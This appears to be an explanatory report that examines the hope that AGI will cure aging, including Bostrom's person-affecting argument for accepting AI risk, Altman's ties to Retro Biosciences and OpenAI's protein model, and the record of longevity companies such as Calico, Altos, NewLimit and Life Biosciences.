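# Life-extension hopes and person-affecting arguments for accelerating AGI

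## What the hope is and how the argument works

Some people who build or fund advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hope it will cure aging in time to help people alive today. They mean either AGI, which would match people at nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The arguments here rarely depend on where the line between the two falls.

This hope leads to an argument about risk. Most people alive today will die within a few decades if nothing extends their lives, so going slowly isn't safe for them, even though advanced AI might kill everyone. A gamble with a large chance of immediate death can still raise their life expectancy if success would extend their lives enough. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

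### The mortality figures

Bostrom puts the toll of continuing without superintelligence at 170,000 deaths a day. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) supports this figure, giving 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 172,600 a day. The count covers every cause, including car crashes and malaria in infancy, so a cure for aging could prevent only some of these deaths.

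The share of deaths attributed to aging depends on what counts as a death from aging. The usual figure is two-thirds. The philosopher Julian Savulescu (2009) told a session of the World Economic Forum that age-related causes accounted for 100,000 of the 150,000 deaths each day. The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey explains this share in *Why it is a sin NOT to strive to develop medicine*. He considers every disease of old age a part of aging, so he counts anything that kills an older person as a death from aging.

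That rule is generous. In *Measuring population ageing*, Chang, Skirbekk and colleagues (2019) counted a disease as age-related only if its incidence among adults rises quadratically with age. They found that 92 of 293 diseases met this stricter rule and accounted for 51.3 percent of the disease burden among people aged 25 and over. This doesn't contradict the two-thirds figure, because burden includes years lived in poor health as well as years lost to early death. Under either rule, the age-related share should grow as populations get older. The United Nations projects that more than half of all deaths will come at age 80 or later by the late 2050s, up from 17 percent in 1995.

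Eliminating these diseases would add fewer years of life than one might guess. Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, grouped 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do most harm, then calculated the effect of eliminating each group. Eliminating the group that gets steadily worse with age raises global life expectancy by 17.4 years, to a little over 90, while eliminating the infant group raises it by 3.3. The benefits grow faster than the reduction in disease. By 2050, eliminating the aging group improves world health about 5.9 times as much as cutting it by a quarter, compared with four times if the benefits were proportional. Even so, a life expectancy of 90 is far short of centuries. In this model, old people who no longer get heart disease or dementia still catch respiratory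 and intestinal infections, and die of them as old people do now.

So the hope has to go beyond a set of cures and include returning bodies to something like their condition at twenty, when infections rarely kill. Nearly all the large numbers in the arithmetic below come from that assumption.

The remaining input is how many more years people can expect to live. Bostrom takes global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, subtracts a median age of a little over 30, and rounds to 40. This is on the low side, because anyone who has reached 30 has already survived childhood. GeoRank, a statistics site that reproduces the United Nations life tables, gives a 30-year-old 48 more years on average, assuming no further progress in medicine. The extra eight years make the gamble slightly less attractive, but they hardly matter if success would add centuries of life.

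### The gamble in small numbers

Take someone with 40 years left who can accept a gamble: death at once with probability $x$, otherwise 200 more years. The gamble gives $(1-x) \times 200$ years on average, which beats 40 as long as $x$ is below 80 percent. More generally, if $L_0$ is life expectancy without the gamble and $L_1$ is life expectancy after winning it, the break-even risk is

$$x^* = 1 - \frac{L_0}{L_1}.$$

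If the gain is only the 17 years from eliminating the diseases of aging, $L_1$ is about 57 and the break-even risk is 30 percent. With a gain of 1,400 years, the break-even risk rises to 97 percent, the headline number in Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch superintelligence.

The 1,400-year figure comes from a mortality hazard, the chance of dying per year. If the hazard stays constant, remaining life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so a 10 percent hazard gives ten years. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year. If that rate stayed constant, their remaining life expectancy would be roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007). By the same rule, a remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a hazard of 2.5 percent.

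The actual risk of death starts low and rises with age, which matters quite a bit for modeling life before AGI. A constant annual risk of 2.5 percent implies 25 deaths a year per thousand people. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French national demographic institute, gives the actual world rate as 7.7. A constant risk can get the average number of remaining years about right while placing far too many deaths in the near future. It implies that about 22 percent of people now living would die during a ten-year delay. GeoRank's tables imply that about 2 percent of 30-year-olds die within ten years, compared with 31 percent of 70-year-olds. Estimates of the harm from delay should therefore use actual death rates by age.

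Years also differ in quality. Health economists account for this with the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in a state half as good counts as half, so 40 years at a weight of 0.8 come to 32 QALYs. Bostrom uses the same measure to let a year of life after superintelligence count for more than a year now, for instance twice as much.

Then there is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less than present ones. At 3 percent, a year of life 24 years from now is worth about half a year today, and one a century from now about a twentieth. With a constant hazard $m$ and a discount rate $r$, the rest of a life is worth $1/(m+r)$ present years. Putting in $r = 3\%$ shrinks the 40 years to 18 and the 1,400 years to 33. A prize that was 35 times the stake is now less than twice the stake, and the break-even risk drops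 from 97 percent to about 44. Nearly all of a 1,400-year life lies in centuries that a person with this discount rate barely cares about. (Whether it is reasonable to care less about one's own later years merely because they are later is an old dispute in philosophy, and here a great deal hangs on it.)

Risk aversion also weakens the case for gambling. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately, and that a $10,000 bonus for heads might not persuade them. The flip is neutral in expected years, so people who refuse it must value each further year less than the one before. If the value of someone's remaining life is the square root of its length in years, then 40 years are worth 6.3 and 80 years are worth 8.9. A half chance of 80 years is then worth about 4.5, much less than a sure 40 years. For someone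 with these preferences and 40 years left, the flip would break even only if heads brought 160 years.

### Whose lives count

All of this arithmetic is about people who already exist. That is a moral choice, and a different one can reverse the result.

Imagine a government that can launch superintelligence today, with a 50 percent chance that everyone dies, or wait a hundred years and reduce that chance to 1 percent. If the launch succeeds, everyone alive at the time gets a very long life. Almost nobody alive today would survive the wait.

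On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, here those who already exist. Someone who holds this view and considers only expected years of life should launch today, since waiting leaves existing people with about 40 more years and launching gives them an even chance of 1,400. The impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist, and someone who holds it should wait. A century's delay would deprive the present generation of long lives, but it would cut the chance of extinction, and so of losing every later generation, from 50 percent to 1 percent. Bostrom reached the same conclusion in 2003 for utilitarians who count future lives. His 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, so its case for accepting high risk applies only to readers who hold that view or give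 it a lot of weight alongside others.

### Where the hope came from

The hope is older than the AI companies. In 1988 Max More and Tom Bell started *Extropy*, a magazine for people who expected technology to remove the limits of human biology, including death. During the 1990s the extropians' mailing list attracted several people who later shaped the debate over AI risk, among them Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is now the best-known advocate of halting AI development. Extropianism was one strand of transhumanism, the broader movement for using technology to improve on human nature. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association.

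The hope gained urgency from the idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than one year of life expectancy per year. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) starts from the fact that, at the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. If medicine also cut the risk at every age by about 10 percent a year, the two effects would cancel. A 70-year-old with a 2 percent chance of dying that year would face a 2.2 percent chance at 71 without medical progress, but about 2 percent with it. If progress were any faster, remaining life expectancy would grow as the person aged.

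For this to work, the first treatments only have to keep people alive until better ones arrive. But someone who just misses them gains very little, and de Grey reckoned that the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to live to 150. A person who believes that, and who is no longer young, might understandably come to resent a decade of delay.

He thought human treatments were at least 25 years away and possibly 100. But he thought that researchers with perhaps $100 million a year in funding would very probably develop a treatment within ten years that tripled the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through their lives. The ten years ended in 2014 without such a treatment. His plan was to repair seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage, and it did not involve AI.

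The inventor Ray Kurzweil connected this hope to AI and gave dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and, in 2045, the "singularity", a merger of human and machine intelligence that transforms everything after it. By 2024, when he published a sequel, he expected longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be in his eighties then.

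Those dates are still ahead, but current trends are far below the required pace. The book by economists that de Grey was reviewing covered falls in death rates of no more than 2 percent a year, a fifth of what he needed. Global life expectancy has risen by about 3 years per decade since 1973, according to the figures Ashwin and colleagues use. That is under four months a year, and part of the gain came from fewer children dying. Kurzweil would reply that he expects AI to break the trend. The slow trend so far can neither refute nor support that forecast.

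The Singularity Summits brought this circle together with investors. The Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's nonprofit, held them every year from 2006 to 2012, and the investor Peter Thiel was one of its backers. Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit, the year he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. By his own later account, he went hoping to meet Thiel, whose venture fund became an early investor. The transhumanist scene therefore helped finance one of the leading AI laboratories, though this could have happened without either man thinking about his own lifespan.

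### Three claims that people run together

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that AGI would defeat aging, that haste is therefore worth the risk, and that the hope of defeating aging motivates AI developers. Each can be true without the others. Someone may be sure that AGI would cure aging and still want a long delay, because they give weight to future generations or dislike gambling with their own life. Haste may be worth the risk even if developers hurry only for money or fame. And a developer may hurry because he hopes to escape old age, even if AGI would not cure aging.

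The three claims also need different evidence. Laboratory results and the record of past forecasts are evidence on whether AGI would defeat aging. Whether haste is worth the risk depends on the models and the moral views behind them. The evidence on motives is what developers say, what they fund and what they decide when safety and speed conflict, and it is easy to read too much into it. A founder who puts a fortune into a longevity company has shown that he wants longer lives, but not that he would accept a greater risk of catastrophe to get them. The cases that follow test the three claims in turn, starting with funding.

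## Sam Altman, Retro Biosciences and OpenAI's protein model

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He is the main backer of Retro Biosciences, a San Francisco company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. He funded Retro's entire founding round, and OpenAI later trained an AI model for Retro's scientists to use.

### Altman's investment

Joe Betts-LaCroix, Sheng Ding and Matt Buckley founded Retro in 2021. The company launched publicly in 2022 with $180 million but was vague about where the money came from. On March 8, 2023, MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) revealed that Altman, then 37, had put up all of it, one of the largest investments an individual had made in a longevity startup.

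Altman's interest in the subject predates Retro. Business Insider's *Sam Altman gave us ChatGPT. Now he wants us to defy death* (2023) dates it to about 2015 or earlier. According to Prakash (2023), he was drawn in by "young blood" research, in which old mice that shared the circulation of young ones seemed to become younger in some respects. Altman helped shape Retro as well as funding it. Ye (2026), in *Retro Biosciences*, reports that he took an interest in plasma dilution, the replacement of part of the liquid in the blood, and suggested that a single company run several programs.

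Altman said in March 2023 that he had put his liquid net worth, the part of his wealth he could readily spend, into two companies. The other was Helion, which is trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. Prakash gives his investment there as $375 million, about twice what he put into Retro. He also said, in words that Gizmodo repeats, "I hope to use a Retro therapy someday." (He had earlier paid a deposit to Nectome, a startup that proposed to preserve people's brains.)

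In January 2025 Altman wrote that superintelligent tools could "massively accelerate scientific discovery and innovation", a line quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Created an AI Model For Longevity Science*. That sentence is about science in general. His remarks about Retro show that he would like to benefit from longevity medicine himself, but he does not say in any of these statements that he wants AGI sooner in order to live longer.

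### How much Retro has raised

Retro's later funding is less certain. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that Retro was raising $1 billion to test three drugs in people. The Italian financier Sandro Salsano was leading the round and had joined the board, and Altman was to contribute some of the money. Some databases have since recorded the $1 billion as if the round had closed. Preqin's *Retro Biosciences, Inc*, for example, lists the money as raised in January 2025.

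Retro Biosciences' own announcement, *Next Phase* (2026), is more modest. Dated May 22, 2026, it reports the "initial close" of a financing round led by 4P Capital at a pre-money valuation of $1.8 billion, which is what the investors agreed the company was worth before they added their money. It doesn't give the amount they added, and Cure (2026), which tracks longevity funding, lists it as undisclosed. The confirmed total is therefore $180 million plus an unknown sum.

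A $5 billion valuation also circulates online. YesPress, a site that profiles companies, says Retro was reportedly seeking that figure in December 2025. It is unconfirmed, and there is some reason to doubt it. Investor.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI Алтман притежава дял за над 2 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian article based on Reuters, describes a court document listing Altman's stake in Retro at $258 million at the end of 2025. That would have been about 5 percent of a $5 billion company, which seems very little for the man who supplied all its founding capital. At $1.8 billion, it would have been about 14 percent. These percentages are rough, since the terms of an investment can make it worth more or less than a plain share of the company.

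### Ten more healthy years

Betts-LaCroix, Retro's chief executive, defends the ten-year goal in Exame's *Startup apoiada por 'pai do ChatGPT' quer adicionar 10 anos* (2025) by arguing that curing cancer would add about three years to life expectancy and curing heart disease about four. Ten years would also be more than half the gain that Ashwin and colleagues calculated for eliminating the diseases of aging.

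By the longevity movement's standards, though, ten extra years is not much. The longevity researcher Peter Fedichev called it a modest aim in a Business Insider article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. It is also a small gain to weigh against the risks of AGI. For someone with 40 years left, ten more would justify at most a 20 percent risk of immediate death. Retro's drugs could also work without AGI, so they are not a reason to take that risk.

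Retro has three lines of research: helping cells clear their waste, replacing old cells with new ones, and returning cells to a younger state. Only the first had reached human trials by the end of 2025.

Cells clear waste through autophagy, delivering damaged proteins and other debris to lysosomes, small acidic compartments where enzymes break them down. With age, and especially in diseases such as Alzheimer's, lysosomes become less acidic and work less well, so toxic proteins build up in neurons. According to Longevity.Technology's *Retro Bio commences first-in-human trial*, Retro's pill, RTR242, should restore the lysosomes so that neurons can clear these proteins. The company hopes to treat people before they have lost much of their mental ability.

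The first volunteer took the drug in Adelaide, Australia, in December 2025. The trial is randomized and double-blind, and it enrolls healthy people aged 18 to 65. *Retro Biosciences*, an entry in the directory of the longevity site Lifespan.io, describes the opening stage, in which six people take a single dose of the drug and two take a placebo at each of five dose levels, from 50 to 800 milligrams. If the safety board approves, other volunteers then take repeated doses. The trial mainly tests whether people tolerate the drug. The researchers also measure how it moves through the body and check biological samples for signs that autophagy has changed.

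By August 2026 Retro had decided to add two higher-dose groups, raising the planned number of volunteers from 76 to 108. Betts-LaCroix told reporters that the preliminary data had shown no serious side effects, according to Inc. Russia. That is encouraging about safety, but the trial hasn't yet found the highest dose people can tolerate, and healthy volunteers can't show whether the drug helps against Alzheimer's. Retro plans to test that in older patients but has not said when. Betts-LaCroix's father died of the disease earlier in 2026.

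Paul Robbins, a University of Minnesota biochemist who studies aging and is not involved in the trial, told reporters that lysosomes were an interesting target, particularly for dementia, but that it was still unclear how RTR242 works or whether it would help people with dementia. Fight Aging!'s *Retro Biosciences Starts a Safety Trial for an Autophagy Promoter* makes the broader criticism that any estimate of what more autophagy would do for human aging is a guess until there are human data. Even a successful Alzheimer's drug would not settle that question. A trial that measured lifespan directly would take decades, so evidence for ten extra years would probably have to be indirect.

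The cell-replacement programs are at an earlier stage. RTR890 consists of new blood stem cells, intended first for leukemia, and RTR888 is a stem-cell therapy for diseases of the central nervous system. Retro also wants to replace microglia, the brain's immune cells, which become chronically inflamed with age. It expected to start testing more of its therapies in people in 2026 and 2027. Both cell replacement and the effort to make cells younger depend on changing a cell's type, which is the step OpenAI helped with.

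### How GPT-4b micro redesigned the proteins

In the 2000s the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka discovered that four proteins can turn an adult cell into a pluripotent stem cell, which can develop into any tissue of the body. Biologists call these proteins (OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC) the Yamanaka factors, and they work by switching genes on and off. But fewer than 0.1 percent of treated cells typically convert, the process can take three weeks or more, and cells from old or sick donors convert even less often.

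Improving the proteins by trial and error is nearly impossible. SOX2 has 317 amino acids and KLF4 has 513. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, the pair has $20^{830}$ possible sequences, or roughly $10^{1080}$. Laboratories usually change a few positions at a time and test a few thousand versions. Software that predicts a protein's shape is also of limited help, because large parts of these proteins have no fixed shape and the proteins work by briefly attaching to many different partners.

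Retro approached OpenAI about a year before their joint work became public in January 2025. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (August 2025) gives the fullest account. To make the model, GPT-4b micro, OpenAI started with a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences. A sequence can be written as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, so a language model can learn its patterns much as it learns those of ordinary text. The rest of the data was biological text and information about three-dimensional structure. For many of the proteins, OpenAI also included a written description, evolutionarily related sequences, and the other proteins they interact with as context.

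The context let Retro's scientists ask the model for a protein with particular properties. They gave it examples and had it propose new versions, much like showing a chatbot a few solved problems before asking it to solve another. They then made the proposed proteins and tested them in fibroblasts, cells from human skin and connective tissue. They judged success by looking for markers, molecules that a cell produces as it turns into a stem cell.

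They began with SOX2. More than 30 percent of the model's proposals produced key markers at higher rates than the natural protein, even though they differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average. OpenAI puts the usual success rate in such screens below 10 percent. For KLF4, 14 proposals, nearly half of those in the screen, beat the best mixtures from the SOX2 round. In an earlier attempt by other scientists, only one of 19 single changes to KLF4 chosen by experts had helped. These comparisons are impressive but loose, because the older screens used different methods and definitions of success.

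Combining the best new versions of both proteins gave the largest effect. The headline figure is a more than 50-fold increase in the expression of stem-cell markers, compared with the natural factors. Ten days into the experiment, two markers that appear late in the conversion were common in cells with the new proteins and undetectable in cells with the natural ones. If the 50-fold figure comes from a similarly early point, it partly reflects faster conversion, and 50 times as many cells would not necessarily finish converting if both groups had three weeks.

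### What the two companies have replicated

The Decoder noted that outside scientists could not check the result when OpenAI and Retro announced it in January 2025, because the companies had not yet published the work. The August account reports further tests. Retro's scientists repeated the combined experiment three times in fibroblasts. They then used a different cell type, mesenchymal stromal cells, from three donors over 50, and delivered the proteins' instructions as messenger RNA instead of with a virus. More than 30 percent of these cells began to produce key markers within seven days. The resulting stem cells could develop into all three basic tissue layers of an embryo, and their chromosomes looked normal.

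So the effect doesn't depend on one donor, one cell type or one delivery method. But the collaborators did these replications themselves, and both companies stood to gain from a good result, since Retro was raising money and OpenAI wanted to show that its models can speed up science. OpenAI has described how it built GPT-4b micro but has not made the model broadly available, which makes it hard for other laboratories to repeat the design step.

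The evidence that the new proteins make cells younger is weaker. Retro's scientists damaged the DNA of fibroblasts with doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, and then added either the new proteins, the natural factors or a fluorescent protein as a control. Cells with the new proteins had less of a marker for broken DNA than the other cells. The most important comparison is between the new proteins and the natural factors, and for this OpenAI gives a p-value of 0.04 for one mixture and none for the other. That is weak support from an experiment with several comparisons. The damage also came from a single drug treatment, whereas old cells accumulate damage over decades.

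An increase in stem-cell markers in a dish also doesn't show that people would live longer. A cell that converts completely loses its original function, and inside a body it can form a tumor. Researchers who want to rejuvenate living tissue therefore aim for partial cellular reprogramming, in which they switch the factors on briefly so that a cell returns to a younger state but keeps its type. Stronger factors might help with that, or they might make it harder to stop before the cell loses its type. The benefit is clearer for companies that need large numbers of stem cells to make replacement blood or brain cells, because they gain directly if more cells convert and do so sooner.

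Boris Power, who leads research partnerships at OpenAI, said of the project that problems that once took years can shift in days. That may be true of designing a protein. RTR242, a small molecule rather than one of the redesigned proteins, took 15 months to go from the choice of a disease to the first human dose, and Retro was still testing its safety eight months later. AI will have to shorten those stages too if it is to extend lives soon.

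### Altman's two roles

Altman owns part of Retro but holds no direct equity in OpenAI, where he earned a salary of $66,000 in 2024. "I'm doing this because I love it," he told a Senate hearing in 2023. This arrangement creates an odd incentive, because if OpenAI's help makes Retro more valuable, Altman gets richer whether or not OpenAI earns anything from it.

In a note at the end of its August 2025 account, OpenAI discloses that Altman is an investor in Retro and states that its research team formed the collaboration. This is consistent with the earlier report that Retro approached OpenAI first, but it doesn't settle whether a startup without Altman's money would have received a custom model.

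Concern about Altman's investments predates the Retro project. When OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, directors were uneasy about how little they knew of his holdings. A new board created an audit committee and brought in stricter conflict-of-interest rules, but OpenAI never published the details, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. Outsiders therefore can't check how the rules applied to Retro. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests* notes that the boards of public companies typically bar top executives from holding significant stakes in outside ventures.

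The issue came up in court in May 2026, in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, sought $150 billion and Altman's removal. Musk's lawyer presented the document that valued the Retro stake, which listed nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Altman's holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion, including $1.7 billion in Helion. Altman denied wrongdoing and testified that he had withdrawn from key discussions with companies he had invested in. Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's filings, and a House committee asked Altman about the company's conflict policies.

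Recusal is a limited safeguard. Altman recused himself from the formal decisions about Helion, yet Business Today reports that he proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in the company. Staff may find it hard to treat their chief executive's suggestion like any other, even if he takes no part in the final decision. There is no comparable report of him pressing OpenAI to help Retro.

Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), one of the harshest critiques, describes OpenAI in its title as Altman's private cash machine. It claims that OpenAI partnered with Retro soon after he invested and that the partnership pushed up Retro's valuation. The timing is wrong, since Altman funded Retro at its founding in 2021 and the joint project began around the start of 2024. The partnership could plausibly have raised the valuation, but its effect is hard to isolate because Retro also took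 a drug into human trials in December 2025. Altman's $180 million investment was worth $258 million by the end of that year, a paper gain of 43 percent over about four years, or less if he had added money in the meantime.

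## Longevity companies backed by Google, Bezos, Thiel and Armstrong

Sam Altman runs an AI company and funds a longevity company. Most other wealthy backers of longevity research have looser ties to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Brian Armstrong, for example, runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and has no prominent role in building or financing such systems. The best-known longevity companies backed by Google and these investors have raised several billion dollars since 2013, but none has brought a treatment to market.

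| Company | Known money | Scientific bet | State in October 2026 | Backer's tie to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calico | $1.75 billion from AbbVie, plus Alphabet's share | Drugs based on the biology of aging | Two drugs in trials for inherited diseases | Alphabet, Google's parent, owns Google DeepMind |
| Altos Labs | About $3 billion | Partial reprogramming | No drug disclosed | Bezos (unconfirmed as a backer), through Amazon's stake in Anthropic |
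| NewLimit | More than $600 million | Partial reprogramming | First human trial planned for 2027 | None known for Armstrong; Thiel's fund also invests |
| Unity Biotechnology | At least $200 million | Killing worn-out cells | Closed | Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind and OpenAI |

### Calico

Google announced Calico in September 2013 to take on "the challenge of aging and associated diseases", according to the launch statement quoted in Lifespan.io's directory entry *Calico Labs, LLC*. Google co-founder Larry Page championed the project, and Arthur Levinson, former head of the biotechnology company Genentech, leads it. The plan was to work out the basic biology of aging first, then develop drugs from it.

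Much of the money came from the drug company AbbVie, which paid $1.75 billion between 2013 and 2022, according to Fierce Biotech's *AbbVie to end Calico collab after 11-year run, plans layoffs*. The partners contributed equally when they renewed the deal. If Calico matched AbbVie throughout, their joint budget was about $3.5 billion, more than Altos had at its launch.

Their most important drug was fosigotifator, which activates eIF2B, a group of proteins that cells need to start making new protein. Stress slows eIF2B down, and the partners hoped that restoring it would protect nerve cells in ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The drug did not significantly slow the disease over 24 weeks compared with placebo. A similar drug from Denali Therapeutics also failed, which suggests that the problem was the approach to ALS and not just Calico's drug. AbbVie ended the partnership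 in November 2025. By then the partners had taken five drugs into human trials, and Calico had more than 20 early-stage programs.

Fosigotifator may still help people with vanishing white matter disease, a rare brain disorder caused by mutations in the genes for eIF2B. Calico (2026) announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the drug "breakthrough" status for this disease, which speeds up development and review. Calico's lead product is now an antibody for an inherited kidney disease, according to BIO's *Calico Life Sciences* (2026). The antibody blocks a protein called PAPP-A. Mice without that protein live unusually long, which links the work to aging, but the trial will test whether the antibody helps kidneys.

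Calico hasn't yet run a trial that could show slower aging in people. Thirteen years is not unusually long for drug development, but it is a long time for someone hoping to be rescued from old age.

### Altos Labs and the question of Bezos

Altos Labs launched in January 2022 with about $3 billion. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) calls it probably the largest bioscience start-up ever. The company aims to rejuvenate cells through partial cellular reprogramming. MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that Altos was recruiting university scientists with lavish salaries and the freedom to do basic research on how cells age. It planned institutes in California, Britain and Japan.

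Jeff Bezos probably invested in Altos, which many accounts treat as his longevity company, but the evidence is thin and the amount is unknown. MIT Technology Review's sources had heard about his investment from the company. The magazine did confirm that the investor Yuri Milner and his wife Julia had invested through a foundation. The Economist's *A $3bn bet on finding the fountain of youth* described Bezos's investment as a rumor that Altos would not confirm, and National Geographic was still writing in August 2026 that part of the money "reportedly" came from him. BioSpace's *NewLimit snags $435M after seeing age reversal in human liver cells* presents his investment as fact.

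Altos Labs has broad aims but does not promise immortality. In its launch statement, reprinted by Lifespan.io in *Altos Labs’ $3 Billion Launch to Reverse Cellular Aging*, the company said it aimed to reverse disease, injury and disability by restoring the health of cells. It is also developing generative AI models of healthy cells and organs, according to its *About* page. Its scientists publish research, but by mid-2026 the company had not disclosed which drugs it was developing, according to BioSpace. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the $3 billion has achieved.

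### NewLimit's liver treatment

Armstrong founded NewLimit in 2021 with Blake Byers, a former partner at Google's venture fund, and Jacob Kimmel, a computational biologist who is now its chief executive. The company had raised more than $200 million before 2026, according to the journalist Amy Dockser Marcus. That year it raised another $435 million in a round led by Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded. Axios' *Longevity medicine's do-or-die moment* (2026) puts the company's value after the new round at $3.1 billion.

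NewLimit is looking beyond the Yamanaka factors for combinations of transcription factors that might restore youthful function in a particular type of cell. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on and off. The company chose to start with the liver. Its treatment is messenger RNA for the chosen factors, packed in tiny fat particles. Liver cells take up the particles and use the RNA to make the factors. Because cells soon break RNA down, the effect on the genes should stop without a second drug to turn it off.

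According to Fierce Biotech's *New heights for NewLimit as anti-aging biotech nabs $435M*, the treatment helped old livers regenerate in animal tests and made old mice better at handling alcohol. Kimmel said untreated old mice stayed heavily sedated for hours, while treated ones coped like young mice. NewLimit also reports that it reversed the age of old human liver cells in the laboratory. These are the company's own results, and other laboratories can't repeat the experiments because Kimmel won't name the factors, saying only that there are fewer than ten. The treated mice probably have healthier livers, but they may not live longer.

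NewLimit plans to start its first human trial in 2027, in people with fatty livers from several causes. The next stage would focus on liver disease caused by alcohol. Kimmel expects wider benefits because he thinks the age of the liver contributes to metabolic syndrome, a cluster of problems that includes obesity and diabetes. NewLimit is also preparing treatments for the cells that line blood vessels and for T cells, a type of immune cell. It will take years to find out whether any of these treatments work in people.

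### Three patients with glaucoma

The first human results on partial reprogramming came from Life Biosciences, which the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair co-founded in 2017. The company is testing a treatment called ER-100 for optic nerve damage. It raised $80 million in 2026, much less than Altos's funding.

Glaucoma damages and eventually kills retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. Current treatments lower the pressure in the eye, which can slow the damage but doesn't bring back lost vision. ER-100 is for ganglion cells that are alive but work badly. A doctor injects the eye with a modified virus that carries the genes for three of the four Yamanaka factors. The fourth, MYC, can promote cancer, so the company leaves it out. Patients activate the added genes by taking doxycycline, a common antibiotic, every day for eight weeks, and doctors can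 switch the genes off by stopping the pills.

The eye is a convenient place to start because it is enclosed and has a muted immune response, and doctors can test vision repeatedly. National Geographic describes the first injection, in April 2026, into the left eye of a man in his early seventies who could see about half of what was in front of him. Life Biosciences (2026) announced it only in June, so some reports give that date. The trial will include up to 18 people, according to 凤凰网's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), a Chinese news report. Twelve have glaucoma and six have NAION, sudden vision loss caused by poor blood flow to the optic nerve. Each person gets the treatment in one eye, and the first group receives the lowest dose.

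On October 8, 2026, Life Biosciences reported results from the first three glaucoma patients, 56 days after their injections. None had a serious side effect, and the company attributed the milder ones to the injection procedure, the steroids given to prevent inflammation, or existing conditions. Two of the three did better on a visual field test, in which patients look for faint lights at many points. For both, at least 28 percent of the points improved by more than 4 decibels, which means the patient could detect a light there at least 2.5 times dimmer than before.

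Three patients can tell us very little about safety. If a side effect affects a fraction $p$ of patients, the chance that none of the three has it is $(1-p)^3$. A group of three would have no cases one time in eight if the side effect affected half of all patients, and one time in twenty if it affected 63 percent. Even if none of the 18 planned patients had the side effect, the same one-in-twenty standard would rule out only rates above about 15 percent. Tumors, one of the main worries about reprogramming, could also take much longer than 56 days to appear.

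The improvement in vision is harder to interpret because there was no control group and everyone knew they were getting the treatment. Visual field scores vary from one session to the next, especially where vision is already damaged, and people often get better at the test with practice. Suppose 30 percent of untreated patients would show a gain this large for those reasons alone. Then at least two out of three would show it about 22 percent of the time:

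$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 \approx 0.22.$$

The 30 percent is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much lower. Practice and the antibiotic should affect both eyes, so the company could have reduced the uncertainty by reporting results for the untreated eyes. Its announcement omits those results and the average change across the whole visual field.

James Tsai, a glaucoma specialist at Mount Sinai in New York who is not involved in the trial, called the news exciting but very early. He told Business Insider that the treatment might have strengthened existing signals in patients who still had some vision, without regenerating tissue. It is unclear whether the gains will last now that the patients have stopped the antibiotic. Park (2026) was right to include "may" in the title *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, because a vision test can't show whether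 the cells became younger.

The results do justify continuing. The trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose for the next group, and a clear benefit in a larger, controlled trial would be an advance. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies aging at the University of Washington, told Axios that success would be a watershed for the field. But such a trial would test a treatment for glaucoma, not for aging in the rest of the body. Treating the whole body would mean reaching many kinds of cells, each of which might need a different dose or combination of factors.

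### Thiel's holdings and the end of Unity

In 2006 Thiel pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which Aubrey de Grey had co-founded to support research on reversing aging. He has since put $700 million into dozens of life-extension start-ups, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It is unclear how much of this was his own money and how much came from investors in his funds.

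His holdings also include the field's clearest failure, Unity Biotechnology, whose early backers included both Thiel and Bezos. Senescent cells have stopped dividing but don't die. They build up with age and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. Removing them delays several diseases of old age in mice, so Unity set out to develop drugs that would do the same in people. It raised $116 million in 2016 and another $85 million when it went public in 2018.

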